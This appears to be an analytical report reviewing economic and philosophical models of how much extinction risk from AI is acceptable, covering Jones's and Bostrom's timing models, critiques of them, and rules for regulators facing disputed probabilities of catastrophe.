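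Evidence on the value of life suggests a lower γ. Lashkari's *Discussion of "How Much Should We Spend to Reduce AI's Existential Risk?"* cites studies in which a 1 percent rise in income raises the value people put on their lives by between 0.5 and 1 percent. In Jones's framework, this implies a γ of only 0.3 to 0.8. With γ at 0.5, the value of a year of life falls from six years of consumption towards two as people get richer, so it never reaches ten. By this report's calculation, the society should then run AI for ever, although extinction becomes certain in the long run. The studies compare people at existing incomes, and a curve that fits them may be badly wrong at a thousand times those incomes. Still, they don't support the γ of 2 or 3 that makes Jones's planner cautious.

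### Longer lives

Halving mortality reverses much of the effect of curvature. Jones's planner discounts future welfare by 1 percent a year after allowing for births, and by another 1 percent because people die. Cutting mortality to half a percent reduces the total from 2 to 1.5 percent, which makes a steady stream of welfare worth a third more. For that gain alone, the planner would accept a 25 percent chance of losing everything, since 0.75 × 4/3 = 1. The last two columns barely change between γ of 2 and γ of 3 because curvature makes extra consumption less valuable to the rich, but not extra years.

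### Changing the rule and keeping the model

Jones maximises expected utility throughout. The following results for other rules are this report's own calculations.

Jones's simple model has two outcomes, extinction with a utility of 0 and survival with a utility of u(c). Buchak's rule applies the risk function r to the chance of survival. If r(p) = pᵏ, that chance counts as e^(−kδT), so k multiplies δ. A chooser with k = 2 treats an annual risk of 1 percent as an expected-utility maximiser would treat 2 percent, and never starts AI, even with log utility. The table shows the years of AI and the actual extinction risk when g is 10 percent and δ is 1 percent.

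| k | γ = 1 | γ = 2 | γ = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (expected utility) | 40 years, 33% | 4.5 years, 4% | 2.4 years, 2% |
| 1.2 | 23 years, 21% | 2.9 years, 3% | 1.5 years, 2% |
| 1.5 | 6.7 years, 6% | 0.9 years, 1% | 0.5 years, 0.5% |
| 1.67 or more | 0 | 0 | 0 |

AI never starts once k reaches about 1.67, where 10/k falls to 6. Someone with this k isn't extremely cautious. They value a coin toss between 0 and 100 units of utility at about 31, and would still have chosen open release in the three-policy example. The threshold is much higher with Lashkari's lower curvature, with k having to reach 5 at a γ of 0.5.

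The one-time choice is less sensitive to k. If we treat welfare after survival as certain, a k of 2 roughly halves the acceptable risks. For 10 percent growth, they fall from 35 to 19 percent with γ near 1, and from 4.9 to 2.5 percent with γ at 2. If AI also halves mortality, the acceptable risk with γ at 2 falls from 29 to 16 percent. Moderate risk aversion therefore makes Jones's planner accept less risk, but it rules out AI only when the benefits were already fairly close to the costs.

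Maximin rules out AI at any positive δ, for the same reason that it rules out the flight to Chicago for Harsanyi's New Yorker. This result also assumes that doing without AI is perfectly safe. Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2025) criticise that assumption in *Existential Risk and Growth*. They argue that if dangerous technologies already exist, further development can lower the total risk by speeding up solutions or by making society rich enough to pay for safety. And if humanity might die out with or without AI, the worst outcome is the same either way, so maximin no longer favours stopping.

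Lashkari suggests applying maxmin expected utility to a set of admissible probabilities of catastrophe. In the simple model, this rule forbids AI whenever γ is at least 1 and the set includes an annual risk of 1.67 percent. Someone who believes the risk is 1.67 percent would make the same recommendation, and so would someone with a k of 1.67 who believes it is 1 percent. An adviser who recommends against AI should therefore say how much of the recommendation comes from her estimate of the danger and how much from her attitude to risk.

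### The value of being alive

Giving death a utility of zero only fixes the starting point of the scale. The planner's choice depends on how far above death ordinary life is, which ū determines. If a year of life were worth three years of consumption instead of six, the expected-utility planner would accept an extinction risk of 50 percent with γ at 1 and 10 percent with γ at 2. If it were worth ten or more years of consumption, the planner would not use AI for any γ of 1 or above.

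This assumption explains much of the gap between Jones's results and those of Growiec and Prettner (2026) in *The Economics of p(doom)*. They compare 1.75 percent growth without transformative AI to much faster growth with it, 30 percent in their main example. That example uses a discount rate of 3 percent and a γ of 1.5, which they consider realistic. A benevolent planner would then accept an immediate extinction risk of at most 0.28 percent. If AI made eventual extinction certain, the planner would accept it only if humanity had at least 196 years first.

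Their utility function is zero at a subsistence level of one unit of consumption, and their results imply that people now consume about 47,000 units. A year of life is then worth about 11 years of consumption with log utility, about 430 with γ of 1.5, and about 47,000 with γ of 2. The last column below, calculated for this report, keeps their growth and discount rates but sets the value of a year of life at Jones's figure of six years of consumption.

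| γ | Acceptable risk in Growiec and Prettner | Acceptable risk if a year of life is worth six years of consumption |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 45% | 59% |
| 1.5 | 0.28% | 16% |
| 2 | 0.001% | 8% |

Growiec and Prettner conclude that with a γ above 1, the planner would avoid transformative AI in nearly all scenarios unless it was almost completely safe. The table suggests that this conclusion depends as much on the value of life as on risk aversion. Jones's figure for the value of life comes from values that regulators use, whereas nobody behaves as if a year of life were worth 430 years of income. Even so, tolerating a risk of 8 or 16 percent does not by itself justify going ahead, since the average estimate of existential risk was above 10 percent in a survey of AI researchers that Jones cites elsewhere.

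### People who don't exist yet

In the simple model, N and ρ drop out of the stopping rule because they scale the benefits and the losses equally. Future people would lose their lives if humanity died out, but they would also enjoy the growth if it survived. Someone who cares about millions of future generations therefore runs AI for exactly as long as someone who cares only about the present generation.

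That agreement disappears in the one-time choice, where consumption would keep growing without AI. When Jones lowers the discount rate, the acceptable risk for infinite consumption falls from 7.1 to 3.1 percent with γ at 2, and from 2.6 to 0.9 percent with γ at 3. The acceptable risk approaches zero as the discount rate approaches zero.

If AI also halves mortality, however, a lower discount rate raises the acceptable risk to more than 90 percent, even with γ at 3. Jones holds the number of births per person constant, so lower mortality makes the population grow faster forever. In his example, the planner's total discount rate falls from 0.55 to 0.05 percent a year, which multiplies the value of a constant stream of welfare by eleven. Jones also shows that the acceptable risk can be high without endless population growth. If the same number of people are born each year but live twice as long,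 the population eventually doubles, and a utilitarian would accept a 50 percent risk of extinction for that outcome.

The result still depends on a larger population. If births fell in step with deaths, the same number of people would be alive at any time, and a planner who adds up years of good life would see no gain. People alive today would still benefit, because they would get the extra years. The argument from longer lives is therefore much stronger for people who already exist than for everyone who might exist. Harsanyi's assumption of an equal chance of being anyone doesn't settle which group to count, because his formula averages over a fixed set of people, and extinction changes who is in that set.

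A related problem is that Jones treats a 10 percent chance of extinction as equivalent to the certain death of 10 percent of the population. He acknowledges that many people would consider extinction worse, which would lower the acceptable risks. Growiec and Prettner (2025) explain in *The Paradox of Doom* that the two are equivalent for a purely selfish person, who has a 10 percent chance of dying either way. They differ for someone who cares about her descendants, because births can make up for individual deaths but not for extinction.

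### Paying to reduce the risk

Jones (2025), in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, assumes that AI will arrive regardless and asks how much safety is worth. Someone whose life is worth $10 million should be willing to pay $100,000, more than a year's GDP per person in the United States, to avoid a 1 percent risk of death. Jones estimates that the country gave up about 4 percent of GDP during the Covid-19 pandemic, which had a mortality risk of around 0.3 percent.

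In his main case, Jones assumes a 1 percent risk of extinction over ten years, at most half of which can be removed by spending. Spending a full year's GDP on safety would eliminate half of that removable part. With γ at 2, he finds that society should spend 15.8 percent of GDP every year for the decade, even if it ignores future generations. If society also values one future generation the size of the present population, the figure rises to 29.5 percent. Across 10 million simulations with different assumptions, the best amount averages 8.1 percent, although it is zero in a third of them.

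These amounts look too high by the paper's own value of life. Spending 15.8 percent for ten years costs each person about 1.6 years of income and lowers the risk from 1 percent to 0.67 percent. Jones values the life a person has left at the end of the decade at roughly 120 years of consumption, so the gain is worth about 0.4 years. The formula appears to count ten years of protection but only one year of spending. By this report's calculation, counting all ten years of spending makes the best amount zero in the main case, and 15.8 percent is best at a risk of 10 percent. The median estimates in the survey of AI researchers were 5 or 10 percent, depending on the question, so heavy spending may still be justified, but a 1 percent risk doesn't justify it in this model.

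Buchak's rule raises the recommended spending on AI safety. With a k of 2, each reduction in risk counts for almost twice as much, which is like doubling the original risk. Maximin, which forbids AI in Jones's other model, recommends spending nothing on AI safety in this one. Some chance of extinction remains however much society spends, and in that worst case the money has only reduced what people consumed beforehand.

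Governments spend far less on comparable dangers. Chevalier (2025), in *Existential AI risk*, estimates that American spending on asteroid defence implies a value of about $0.75 million per life, a tenth of the benchmark she takes from Jones. Spending may be low because people think extinction is less bad than the sum of the individual deaths, because they are poor at judging tiny probabilities, or because each country has an incentive to let others pay. The last two explanations seem more likely, because a value of $0.75 million per life would make a year of life worth less than a year's average consumption.

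Jones notes that it may be best to delay AI until it is safer, but he doesn't model the delay, as Nick Bostrom's timing model does. Gan (2026), in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, studies delay without assigning a value to extinction. Instead, a regulator limits both the monthly risk of losing control of AI and how late each advance may arrive. In one plan, a laboratory first devotes all its computing power to safety research, then follows the development path it would otherwise have taken from the start. Even if safety research is barely productive enough for the plan to work, the chance of catastrophe falls from 75 to 8 percent, and customers lose 13 percent of the value of five years of AI services.

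Gan reports the two figures without converting one into the other, so the regulator still has to decide whether 8 percent is acceptable. If the catastrophe were extinction, Jones's planner with a γ of 2 would not accept that risk for 10 percent growth alone, but would if AI also halved mortality.

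## When to launch superintelligence: Bostrom's model for people now alive

In Jones's model, longer lives often did more than economic growth to make a risk of extinction acceptable. Longer lives are also central to the philosopher Nick Bostrom's *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026). He asks when to launch an AI far more capable than people, if success would bring cures for disease and ageing and failure would kill everyone. He counts only the interests of people who already exist, which philosophers call a person-affecting perspective.

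Bostrom compares humanity to a patient with severe heart disease who must decide whether and when to have dangerous surgery. He rejects the comparison between building superintelligence and playing Russian roulette, in which anyone who declines to play is safe, because about 170,000 people already die every day.

### Now or never

The average person alive today has about 40 years left. Healthy 20-year-olds in rich countries have roughly a 0.07 percent chance of dying each year, and if medicine could keep everyone at that level, life expectancy would be about 1,400 years. If an immediate launch kills everyone with probability x, it raises life expectancy when

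(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40

which holds for any x below about 97 percent. If success added only 20 years, the limit would be 33 percent, or 67 percent if life also became twice as good.

At a 97 percent risk of death, the average person could expect 42 more years, but only because of a 3 percent chance of living for 1,400. A critic pointed out in the online discussion of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* that killing 97 percent of people so that the rest could live for 1,400 years would give the same average. Bostrom replied that he had not called such a risk acceptable. The calculation measures only life expectancy and does not account for how the years are distributed among people or the possibility that extra years lose value.

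### How long to wait

Waiting gives researchers time to make the AI safer, but people die in the meantime. Let m₀ be the annual death rate before launch (1/40) and m₁ the rate after a successful one (1/1,400). The risk of catastrophe starts at p₀ and falls at rate r. Launching after t years gives an expected remaining life of

E(t) = (1 − e^(−m₀t))/m₀ + e^(−m₀t) × (1 − p₀e^(−rt))/m₁

The part before the plus sign counts the years before launch. The rest multiplies the chance of living to see the launch by the chance that it succeeds and the length of life that follows. Life expectancy is highest if the launch happens when the risk has fallen to

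p* = (m₀ − m₁)/(m₀ + r)

If safety work removes 10 percent of the remaining risk each year, p* is about 19 percent. The best wait is then 9.4 years if the risk starts at 50 percent and eight months if it starts at 20 percent. Below 19 percent, the model recommends launching at once. If safety work removes half the risk each year, p* drops to about 3 percent, but a risk of 50 percent falls to that level in only 3.9 years. If it removes 1 percent a year, p* is 69 percent, and the model recommends launching at once even with a 50 percent chance of killing everyone, because waiting reduces the risk so slowly.

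The answer therefore depends heavily on how fast the risk falls during a delay, which nobody knows. Gan assumes that a 12-month pause would cut the chance of catastrophe from 75 to 40 percent, which is close to Bostrom's scenario of halving the risk each year. For that scenario, Bostrom's model recommends waiting 4.6 years if the risk starts at 80 percent. Gan allows a delay of at most 12 months, the estimated time a rival would need to catch up.

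### Discounting, quality of life and curvature

Bostrom then adds three complications. The table shows their effects when safety progress is 10 percent a year, and each row includes the changes from the rows above it. The second column, derived from his formulas, gives the highest risk at which launching now is better than never launching.

| Model | Highest risk, now or never | Wait from 20% risk | Wait from 50% | Wait from 80% |
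|---|---|---|---|---|
| Life-years only | 97% | 8 months | 9.4 years | 13.8 years |
| Future years discounted at 3% | 44% | 2.6 years | 11.3 years | 15.8 years |
| Life after launch twice as good | 72% | None | 6.7 years | 11.1 years |
| Curvature γ of 0.26 | 61% | 1.1 years | 8.4 years | 12.5 years |

Discounting matters so much because most of a 1,400-year life lies far in the future. At 3 percent a year, such a life is worth about 33 undiscounted years and a 40-year life about 18, so the longer life goes from being worth 35 times as much as the ordinary one to less than twice as much. A better life after launch makes people want to launch sooner, but however good that life would be, waiting is still best while the risk is above about 34 percent, because waiting improves the chance of reaching it.

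In the last row, Bostrom drops the assumption that every extra year is equally valuable. He notes that few people would accept a coin toss between doubling their remaining life and dying immediately. He applies the curve that economists use for consumption to the expected number of discounted, quality-adjusted years, so his γ isn't comparable to the γ of 2 or 3 that made Jones's planner cautious about growth.

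Studies in health economics suggest curvature values between 0.15 and 0.35. The next table compares these values with no curvature and with an exponential curve, under which risk aversion increases as the stakes rise. All cases still include discounting and a better life after launch.

| Annual safety progress, initial risk | γ = 0 | γ = 0.15 | γ = 0.26 | γ = 0.35 | Exponential curve |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
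| 1%, 50% | None | 11.8 months | 4.4 years | 7.1 years | None |
| 1%, 80% | 27.1 years | 30.0 years | 31.7 years | 33.0 years | 28.8 years |
| 10%, 20% | None | 1.8 months | 1.1 years | 1.9 years | None |
| 10%, 50% | 6.7 years | 7.7 years | 8.4 years | 9.0 years | 7.4 years |
| 50%, 20% | 1.9 years | 2.1 years | 2.3 years | 2.4 years | 2.1 years |

Curvature never shortens the wait, but it doesn't make the recommendations safe. With γ at 0.26 and safety progress of 10 percent a year, a society that starts with a 50 percent risk still launches at 20.6 percent. If progress is only 1 percent a year, it launches at 47.9 percent.

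Bostrom concludes that even substantial risk aversion doesn't radically change his results, but the range he considers is fairly mild. Someone with a γ of 0.35 values a coin toss between 100 good years and immediate death at about 34 years. His curve also can't sensibly represent much stronger caution, because a γ of 1 or more makes immediate death infinitely bad, so no risk of it is worth taking.

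Buchak's rule doesn't have that problem. If we take the model without curvature and square the chance of a successful launch, as a chooser with r(p) = p² would, the wait rises from zero to 3.4 years when the starting risk is 20 percent, and from 6.7 to about 12 years when it is 50 percent. Such a chooser values the coin toss at 25 years, so she is more cautious than anyone in the table but still willing to take risks.

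Aversion to unknown odds can lengthen or shorten the recommended wait. An adviser who uses maxmin expected utility and thinks the initial risk is between 20 and 50 percent will plan for 50 percent and wait longer. If she instead knows that the risk is 50 percent but is unsure whether safety work removes 1 or 10 percent of it each year, she will plan for 1 percent, which is the worst case for any delay. At that rate, without curvature, the best plan is to launch immediately.

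### Hurrying first and pausing later

Safety research may go faster once the finished system exists, because researchers can test it directly and use it in their work. In one of Bostrom's scenarios, the risk falls at 70 percent a year for the first few months after the system becomes available, at 25 percent for another year, at 5 percent for five years, and at 2 percent from then on. If the system were ready today, the best pause would be 1.3 years for an initial risk of 20 or 50 percent, and 6.3 years for an initial risk of 80 percent.

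If the system were five years away and the risk fell by 5 percent a year until it was ready, a society that could speed up development should do so. With an initial risk of 20 or 50 percent, it should build the system immediately, pause for 1.3 years and launch 3.7 years ahead of schedule. Bostrom calls this "swift to harbor, slow to berth". The advice to speed up assumes that developers will pause once the system is ready, even though pressure from competitors is strongest then.

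He also models safety tests that a system fails with a probability equal to its current risk. The best policy is then to launch early after repeated passes and late after repeated failures. Tests help only if the people in charge are willing to act on the results.

### When concern for the worst off favours speed

The calculations so far have used an average person with 40 years left, but Bostrom's basic formula gives very different answers for other people. The waits below assume undiscounted life-years, an initial risk of 50 percent and safety progress of 10 percent a year.

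| Life expectancy without AI | Risk at which to launch | Best wait |
|---|---|---|
| 60 years | 13% | 12.7 years |
| 40 years | 19% | 9.4 years |
| 10 years | 48% | 4 months |
| 2 years | 82% | None |

Old and ill people have less to lose from a failed launch, and many will die before a safer one. People whose lives are poor or miserable also have less to lose and more to gain. An adviser who prioritizes the worse off gives all these people extra weight, and so recommends a shorter wait than one who counts everybody equally. Bostrom thinks the young populations of poor countries don't reverse this effect, because people there still have fewer years left on average than people in rich countries.

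Giving priority to the worse off favours launching sooner if the worse off are those with the fewest years left. If they are instead those who have lived the fewest years so far, it favours the young, who have more time to wait. Bostrom rejects this second measure with an example in which a 10-year-old and a 20-year-old will both die at 30 unless they get the only dose of a drug that would let them live to 50. The 10-year-old doesn't seem to have a stronger claim to it. Total lifespan is a more plausible measure, and in rich countries it also favours launching sooner, because people around 80 have shorter expected total lives than children, who will benefit from decades of medical progress.

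The best wait would be significantly longer on the view that dying before about 70 is a misfortune but living far beyond 70 adds little, because the young would then have much to lose from an early launch and the old little to gain. Bostrom suspects that this view confuses old age with the illness and loneliness that now accompany it. In a study of hospital patients aged 80 and over, more than two thirds would give up at most one month of a remaining year of life in exchange for excellent health.

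Caution about gambles can therefore conflict with concern for the worst off. In an invented example, Ann has 2 years left and Bob has 60, and each year counts as one unit of utility. Launching now has a 90 percent chance of killing both and a 10 percent chance of giving each 1,400 years.

| Option | Ann | Bob | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never launch | 2 | 60 | 31 |
| Launch, valued by expected years | 140 | 140 | 140 |
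| Launch, valued by Buchak's rule with r(p) = p² | 14 | 14 | 14 |

With Buchak's rule, an adviser who averages the two values rejects the launch, since 14 is less than 31. An adviser who cares only about the person with the worse prospects accepts it under either valuation, because even 14 is better than Ann's 2. But an adviser who uses maximin as a rule for gambles rejects the launch, because its worst outcome is immediate death for both, and without it both live at least two more years.

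People could call either of the last two advisers Rawlsian, but the two advisers disagree about whether to risk everyone's life. Rawls kept his criterion for distribution separate from the maximin rule, so you can't tell from the name alone whether an adviser will recommend delay.

Even priority to the worse off has this ambiguity. Bostrom gives people extra weight according to their prospects without superintelligence. Another adviser might base the extra weight on how lives actually turn out, and a failed launch would leave everyone very badly off. If we take square roots of Ann's and Bob's expected years, launching scores 23.7 and not launching scores 9.2. If we take square roots of the years they actually get and then average over the two possible results, launching scores 7.5 and not launching still scores 9.2.

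### Future generations

The most common objection is that extinction would also prevent future generations from existing. A commenter in the same online discussion calculated the effect if people would give up 10 percent of their own life expectancy for those generations. With an initial risk of 20 percent and safety progress of 10 percent a year, the wait grows from eight months to 11 years. Life expectancy falls from 1,120 to 1,008 years, and the risk at launch falls from about 19 to 6 percent. A modest concern for later generations therefore delays the launch more than any of Bostrom's values for curvature.

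Using an earlier timing model, Binder (2021), in *A Simple Model of AGI Deployment Risk*, similarly found that humanity as a whole could rationally accept a risk of a few percent, but that selfish actors who valued their own survival should accept a higher risk.

Bostrom replied to critics that he doesn't consider the person-affecting view correct, or endorse it all things considered. He thinks it may be part of a more plausible view, and that it is useful to work out its implications separately. He also pointed out that governments spend far more on their present citizens than on people who might live in later ages. This spending doesn't show that governments would, or should, treat extinction as no worse than the deaths of everyone now alive.

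### Consent and other preferences

In *Full speed ahead!*, the mathematician Olle Häggström objects more broadly that Bostrom measures well-being and largely ignores what people want. Bostrom does consider people's concern for their relatives, but argues that it roughly cancels out, because grandparents might accept a delay for their grandchildren and grandchildren might accept more risk for their grandparents. Häggström answers that this argument still covers only people alive today. Someone who wants humanity to continue after her death has a preference that the model omits, even though she exists now.

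Häggström also criticises the paper for not mentioning consent. In *Advanced AI and the ethics of risking everything* (2025), he imagines a taxi driver who offers to jump a rising bridge, saving five minutes at a 1 percent risk of killing you and your family. Anyone sensible would refuse, and refusing is also the right choice under Bostrom's model, because a 1 percent risk of death shortens the expected life of someone with 40 years left by almost five months. The example works better as an argument that the driver has no authority to take the risk without asking. Häggström accepts that requiring everybody's consent would amount to a ban, and asks instead for the agreement of a solid majority of the world's population.

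Nobody has held such a vote, but *Are we Doomed to an AI Race* (2026) cites polling in which 64 percent of Americans said that superintelligence should not be developed until it is demonstrably safe and controllable. That position would be hard to reconcile with launching at a 20 percent risk.

When another commenter raised the issue of consent, Bostrom answered that a patient makes the final decision about surgery but can still benefit from an analysis of the risks. That is a fair defence of doing the calculation, but a launch, unlike surgery, would also endanger people who had refused.

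### Other ways to save lives

Critics also objected that superintelligence isn't the only possible route to longer lives. Bostrom says that if people became confident that aging would slow by 90 percent within five years without superintelligence, it might make sense to wait 50 years for a much safer launch. When he models a sudden fall in mortality to the level he expects from superintelligence, the optimal pauses get longer, especially for people who discount the future less.

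However, he doesn't estimate the chance of such a breakthrough or include it in his main results. He considers a rapid fall in deaths unlikely because new treatments need trials and take time to reach most of the world. In the discussion he agreed that progress in longevity medicine or in cryonics, the preservation of bodies for possible revival, would justify a longer wait, though he noted that few people have chosen cryonics. Pre-superintelligent AI might speed up medical research, which he counts as another reason to pause late.

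### From the model to policy

Häggström's final complaint is about how people will use the paper. He argues that Bostrom presents striking conclusions in favour of speed but can retreat, when challenged, to the claim that he was only exploring one moral view. A commenter made the same charge, and Bostrom conceded that people might well quote the paper in that way.

Bostrom says his analysis doesn't by itself support any particular policy. Nobody can simply choose a launch date, and an attempt to delay might push development into secret or military programmes, or harden into a permanent ban. He prefers a pause in which the leading developer uses up its own lead, because such a pause ends when a competitor catches up. He lists far more ways a pause could go wrong than ways a rush could, and his models include neither. An adviser who cites his waiting times would have to account for both before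 recommending a date.

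## Regulating AI when the probability of harm is disputed

Bostrom's waiting times depend on the initial risk of catastrophe, which nobody can measure and experts disagree about. *Robust Technology Regulation* (Koh and Sanguanmoo, 2024) cites a study of experts and forecasters in which the 25th and 75th percentile estimates of extreme risks from AI differ by a factor of about 100. A regulator who has to set limits on AI development now can't wait for the experts to agree.

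### Minimax regret

Suppose the regulator can permit development, limit it or ban it, and the technology will turn out to be either safe or harmful. The invented figures below give the benefit to society in each case.

| Policy | If safe | If harmful | Regret if safe | Regret if harmful | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Permit | 100 | 0 | 0 | 40 | 40 |
| Limit | 70 | 30 | 30 | 10 | 30 |
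| Ban | 40 | 40 | 60 | 0 | 60 |

A policy's regret in a given case is how much less it achieves than the best policy for that case. If the technology is safe, permitting it yields 100, so limiting it has a regret of 30 and banning it a regret of 60. The minimax regret rule selects the policy whose largest regret is smallest, which here is limiting development.

Maximin selects the ban because it guarantees 40. A regulator who maximizes expected value permits development if the probability of harm is below 50 percent, limits it between 50 and 75 percent, and bans it above 75 percent. If she thinks harm has a 10 percent chance, each of the three rules leads to a different policy.

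*Coping with Inductive Risk When Theories are Underdetermined* (2026) warns that people sometimes confuse maximin with minimax regret. Unlike maximin, minimax regret compares each result with the best one achievable in the same circumstances, so a benefit the regulator gives up counts as a loss.

The choice between maximin and minimax regret affects whether evidence can change the regulator's decision. In *Using Ordinal Voting to Compare the Utilitarian Welfare of a Status Quo* (2024), a planner knows how well the status quo works but knows only a range for a proposed policy, part of which is worse than the status quo. Under maximin, she keeps the status quo whatever the evidence. Under minimax regret, she adopts the proposal if the midpoint of its range is better than the status quo. If our regulator used minimax regret and could only permit or ban, she would permit, because the midpoint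 for permitting is 50 and the value of banning is 40. She would be acting as if harm had a probability of one half, even if she refused to name a probability. *Decision Theory for Treatment Choice Problems with Partial Identification* (2023) calls maximin "ultra-pessimistic" because it ignores data in this way, and traces the criticism to Savage in 1951.

Minimax regret can also favour strict regulation. *Robustness to Model Uncertainties Drives More Rapid CO2 Emissions Reductions* (2026) applied it to 100 candidate climate policies and 100 possible model structures, and found that it favoured faster emissions cuts. In the AI example, suppose a harmful technology would yield −100 if permitted and −30 if limited. The largest regrets become 140 for permitting, 70 for limiting and 60 for banning, so the regulator chooses the ban, as she would under maximin.

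A drawback is that the choice can depend on options the regulator would reject. Add to the original table a crash programme worth 160 if the technology is safe and −60 if it is harmful. The regulator rejects it because its largest regret is 100. But it raises the best possible result in the safe case to 160, so the largest regrets of the other three policies become 60, 90 and 120. Permitting development now has the smallest of these, so she permits it instead of limiting it. Nehring accepted a similar effect in his account of robust choice, but in regulation it would give companies a reason to propose extreme options.

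### When the firm knows more than the regulator

Koh and Sanguanmoo apply worst-case reasoning to a different unknown. In their model, a regulator and an AI firm initially assign the same probability to a technology being harmful. The firm then privately learns more as it develops the technology, and development is irreversible. At any given probability of harm, the firm wants to develop the technology further than the regulator does, for instance because other people bear part of the damage.

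The regulator doesn't know what, if anything, the firm will discover, or how quickly. She sets a schedule of taxes or subsidies that depends on how far the firm goes, and judges each schedule by her expected payoff under the least favourable way the firm could learn. This resembles maxmin expected utility, except that she takes the worst case over ways of learning and holds the initial probability of harm fixed.

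Koh and Sanguanmoo prove that the best guarantee comes from a schedule under which the firm pays a fixed fee, faces no further tax up to a quota, and may not exceed the quota. The quota maximises the sum of the firm's and the regulator's expected payoffs at the initial probability, and the fee equals the firm's expected gain at the quota.

An invented example shows how this works. If the technology is beneficial, each unit of development is worth 1 to the firm and 1 to the public. If it is harmful, developing it to level L costs the firm 0.1L² and the public 0.4L². With a 20 percent probability of harm, the firm would choose level 20 and the public would prefer level 5. Their combined expected payoff is

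(0.8L − 0.02L²) + (0.8L − 0.08L²) = 1.6L − 0.1L²

which is highest at L = 8. The quota is therefore 8 and the fee is 5.12. The quota is above the public's preferred level because the regulator also values the revenue from the fee.

If the firm learns nothing, this schedule gives the regulator 6.4, the most that any schedule can guarantee her. Learning can only improve on that. The firm bears much less of the harm than the public does, so if bad news makes the firm stop before level 8, the public wants to stop too. A tax on each extra unit would make this less reliable, because the firm might then stop to save tax when continuing would be better for everyone.

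The quota guards against a firm that is only slightly optimistic. Suppose a different firm gains 1 per unit if the technology is beneficial and loses 1 if it is harmful. If a test leaves it 51 percent confident of a benefit, it will develop without limit, because each unit has an expected gain of 0.02. If harm to the public grows with the square of the level of development, the public's expected loss has no limit either. Koh and Sanguanmoo show that without a quota, the worst case is typically a firm that keeps watching for a disaster, sees none, and becomes just confident enough to continue. They consider this realistic for pandemics and AI catastrophes, where a period without disasters looks like evidence of safety.

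The quota also stops a firm that has found strong evidence of safety, because the regulator can't tell whether the firm's optimism comes from evidence. She can raise or lower the quota only when what she learns about the technology changes her own beliefs.

The worst-case criterion thus determines the form of the rule, but the limit still depends on the probability of harm. In the example with the quota of 8, a 10 percent probability of harm would raise the quota to 18, and a 50 percent probability would lower it to 2. Experts whose estimates of that probability differ by a factor of 100 could all accept a quota and still have to resolve most of their disagreement, which is about how large it should be.

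Koh and Sanguanmoo (2026), in *Technology Speed Limits*, add that people can learn about a technology by waiting as well as by developing it. The best guarantee now comes from a cap that changes over time, following the path the regulator would choose if she controlled the technology herself and had only her own information. A firm may go slower than the cap without harming the public, because a firm so eager to develop slows down only when it has good reason to. When there are finitely many levels of technology, this cap is also the only robust rule that the regulator would never have grounds to replace later.

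The recommended pace follows from the assumptions that nobody can reverse a technology's progress and that the regulator's information improves with time or scale. The paper doesn't specify how fast is too fast, although it describes the 2023 call for a pause on giant AI experiments as premature in hindsight.

### Caution without aversion to risk

A regulator who maximises expected value can also recommend a slow pace. Unlike the planner in Jones's model, who maximises expected utility with a curved utility function, the planner in *Regulating Transformative Technologies* (Acemoglu and Lensman, 2024) is risk-neutral. She thinks there is a 20 percent chance that AI will turn out to have disastrous uses. If it does, the disaster arrives after 20 years on average, and half of the sectors using AI can't switch back. The damage is between one and five times a sector's output.

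As years pass without a disaster, the planner's estimated probability of one falls to about 8 percent after 20 years and 3 percent after 40. She lets the least dangerous sectors adopt AI first and the rest later. Full adoption takes about 40 years if AI's growth rate is 0.6 percentage points higher than the old technology's, and almost 60 years if it is 1.8 points higher.

In the model, a better technology should spread more slowly because a more capable AI does more damage when people misuse it, and because a short delay loses little of output's total discounted value when output is growing fast. The model's formula implies that the faster technology starts to spread sooner, after about 9 years instead of 18, since it overtakes the old one earlier. Adoption then takes longer to reach the most dangerous sectors. Acemoglu and Lensman find that faster growth speeds up adoption instead when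 damages are smaller than a sector's gains from AI.

Their slow pace depends on assuming that some adoption is irreversible and that learning about the danger depends only on time, not on how much people use AI. Gans (2024), in *How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption*, changes the second assumption. His regulator also maximises expected value, but she discovers harm only if people use AI, and more use makes discovery more likely.

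Suppose AI brings a benefit of 1 per period, and harmful AI also does damage of 4. There are two periods, and the second counts 90 percent as much as the first. The table shows how much AI the regulator should allow in the first period, according to Gans's model with these invented figures.

| Probability of harm | No learning | Learning from use, reversible | Learning from use, irreversible |
|---|---|---|---|
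| 20% | 100% | 100% | 69% |
| 28% | None | 100% | 42% |
| 45% | None | None | None |

If the probability of harm is 28 percent, AI has a negative expected value in the first period, but using it shows whether to continue. If adoption is reversible, that information is worth the expected loss as long as the probability of harm is below about 39 percent. If adoption is irreversible, learning makes an optimistic regulator more cautious and a moderately pessimistic one less cautious.

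So these two models recommend different speeds even though neither regulator dislikes risk or unknown odds. Which model fits depends on the harm. Gans accepts that laboratory tests work well for drugs and building materials, but argues that they can miss how people adapt to AI over time, for example in schools. His argument for early use is much weaker when the possible harm is extinction, because minor incidents might give useful warnings but nobody could learn from the catastrophe itself.

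### Promising both safety and speed

Gan's regulator doesn't know how much protection safety research provides. She promises to limit monthly risk to about 1.6 percent for each of three companies and the delay to 12 months, and she requires both promises to hold even at the lowest research productivity she can't rule out.

Without safety research, the final system in Gan's scenario would be about 57 times too dangerous, so research must halve the risk almost six times. If all computing power went to safety research, each halving would take 2.9 months at the estimated productivity, for a total of about 17 months. Development can take at most 30 months, 18 at full speed plus the permitted delay. If research is less than 0.57 times as productive as estimated, no policy can meet both promises. At 0.69 times or more, doing safety research first and then resuming development can meet them. Gan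 leaves open whether any policy can do so between these figures.

The regulator sets the pace here using a lower bound on the productivity of safety research. She needs evidence for that bound, but she doesn't need probabilities for the values above it. If she can't rule out that safety research is useless, she can't guarantee meeting any limit that depends on it, however long she waits.

### The precautionary principle

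The legal counterpart of these rules is the precautionary principle. As Druzin, Boute and Ramsden (2025) state it in *Confronting Catastrophic Risk*, when significant harm is possible and delay may have irreversible consequences, a lack of full scientific certainty is no reason to postpone preventive measures. They argue that this is a general principle of international law, and that together with the human right to life it obliges states to regulate the risk of human extinction from AI. They acknowledge that lawyers still dispute the principle's exact content.

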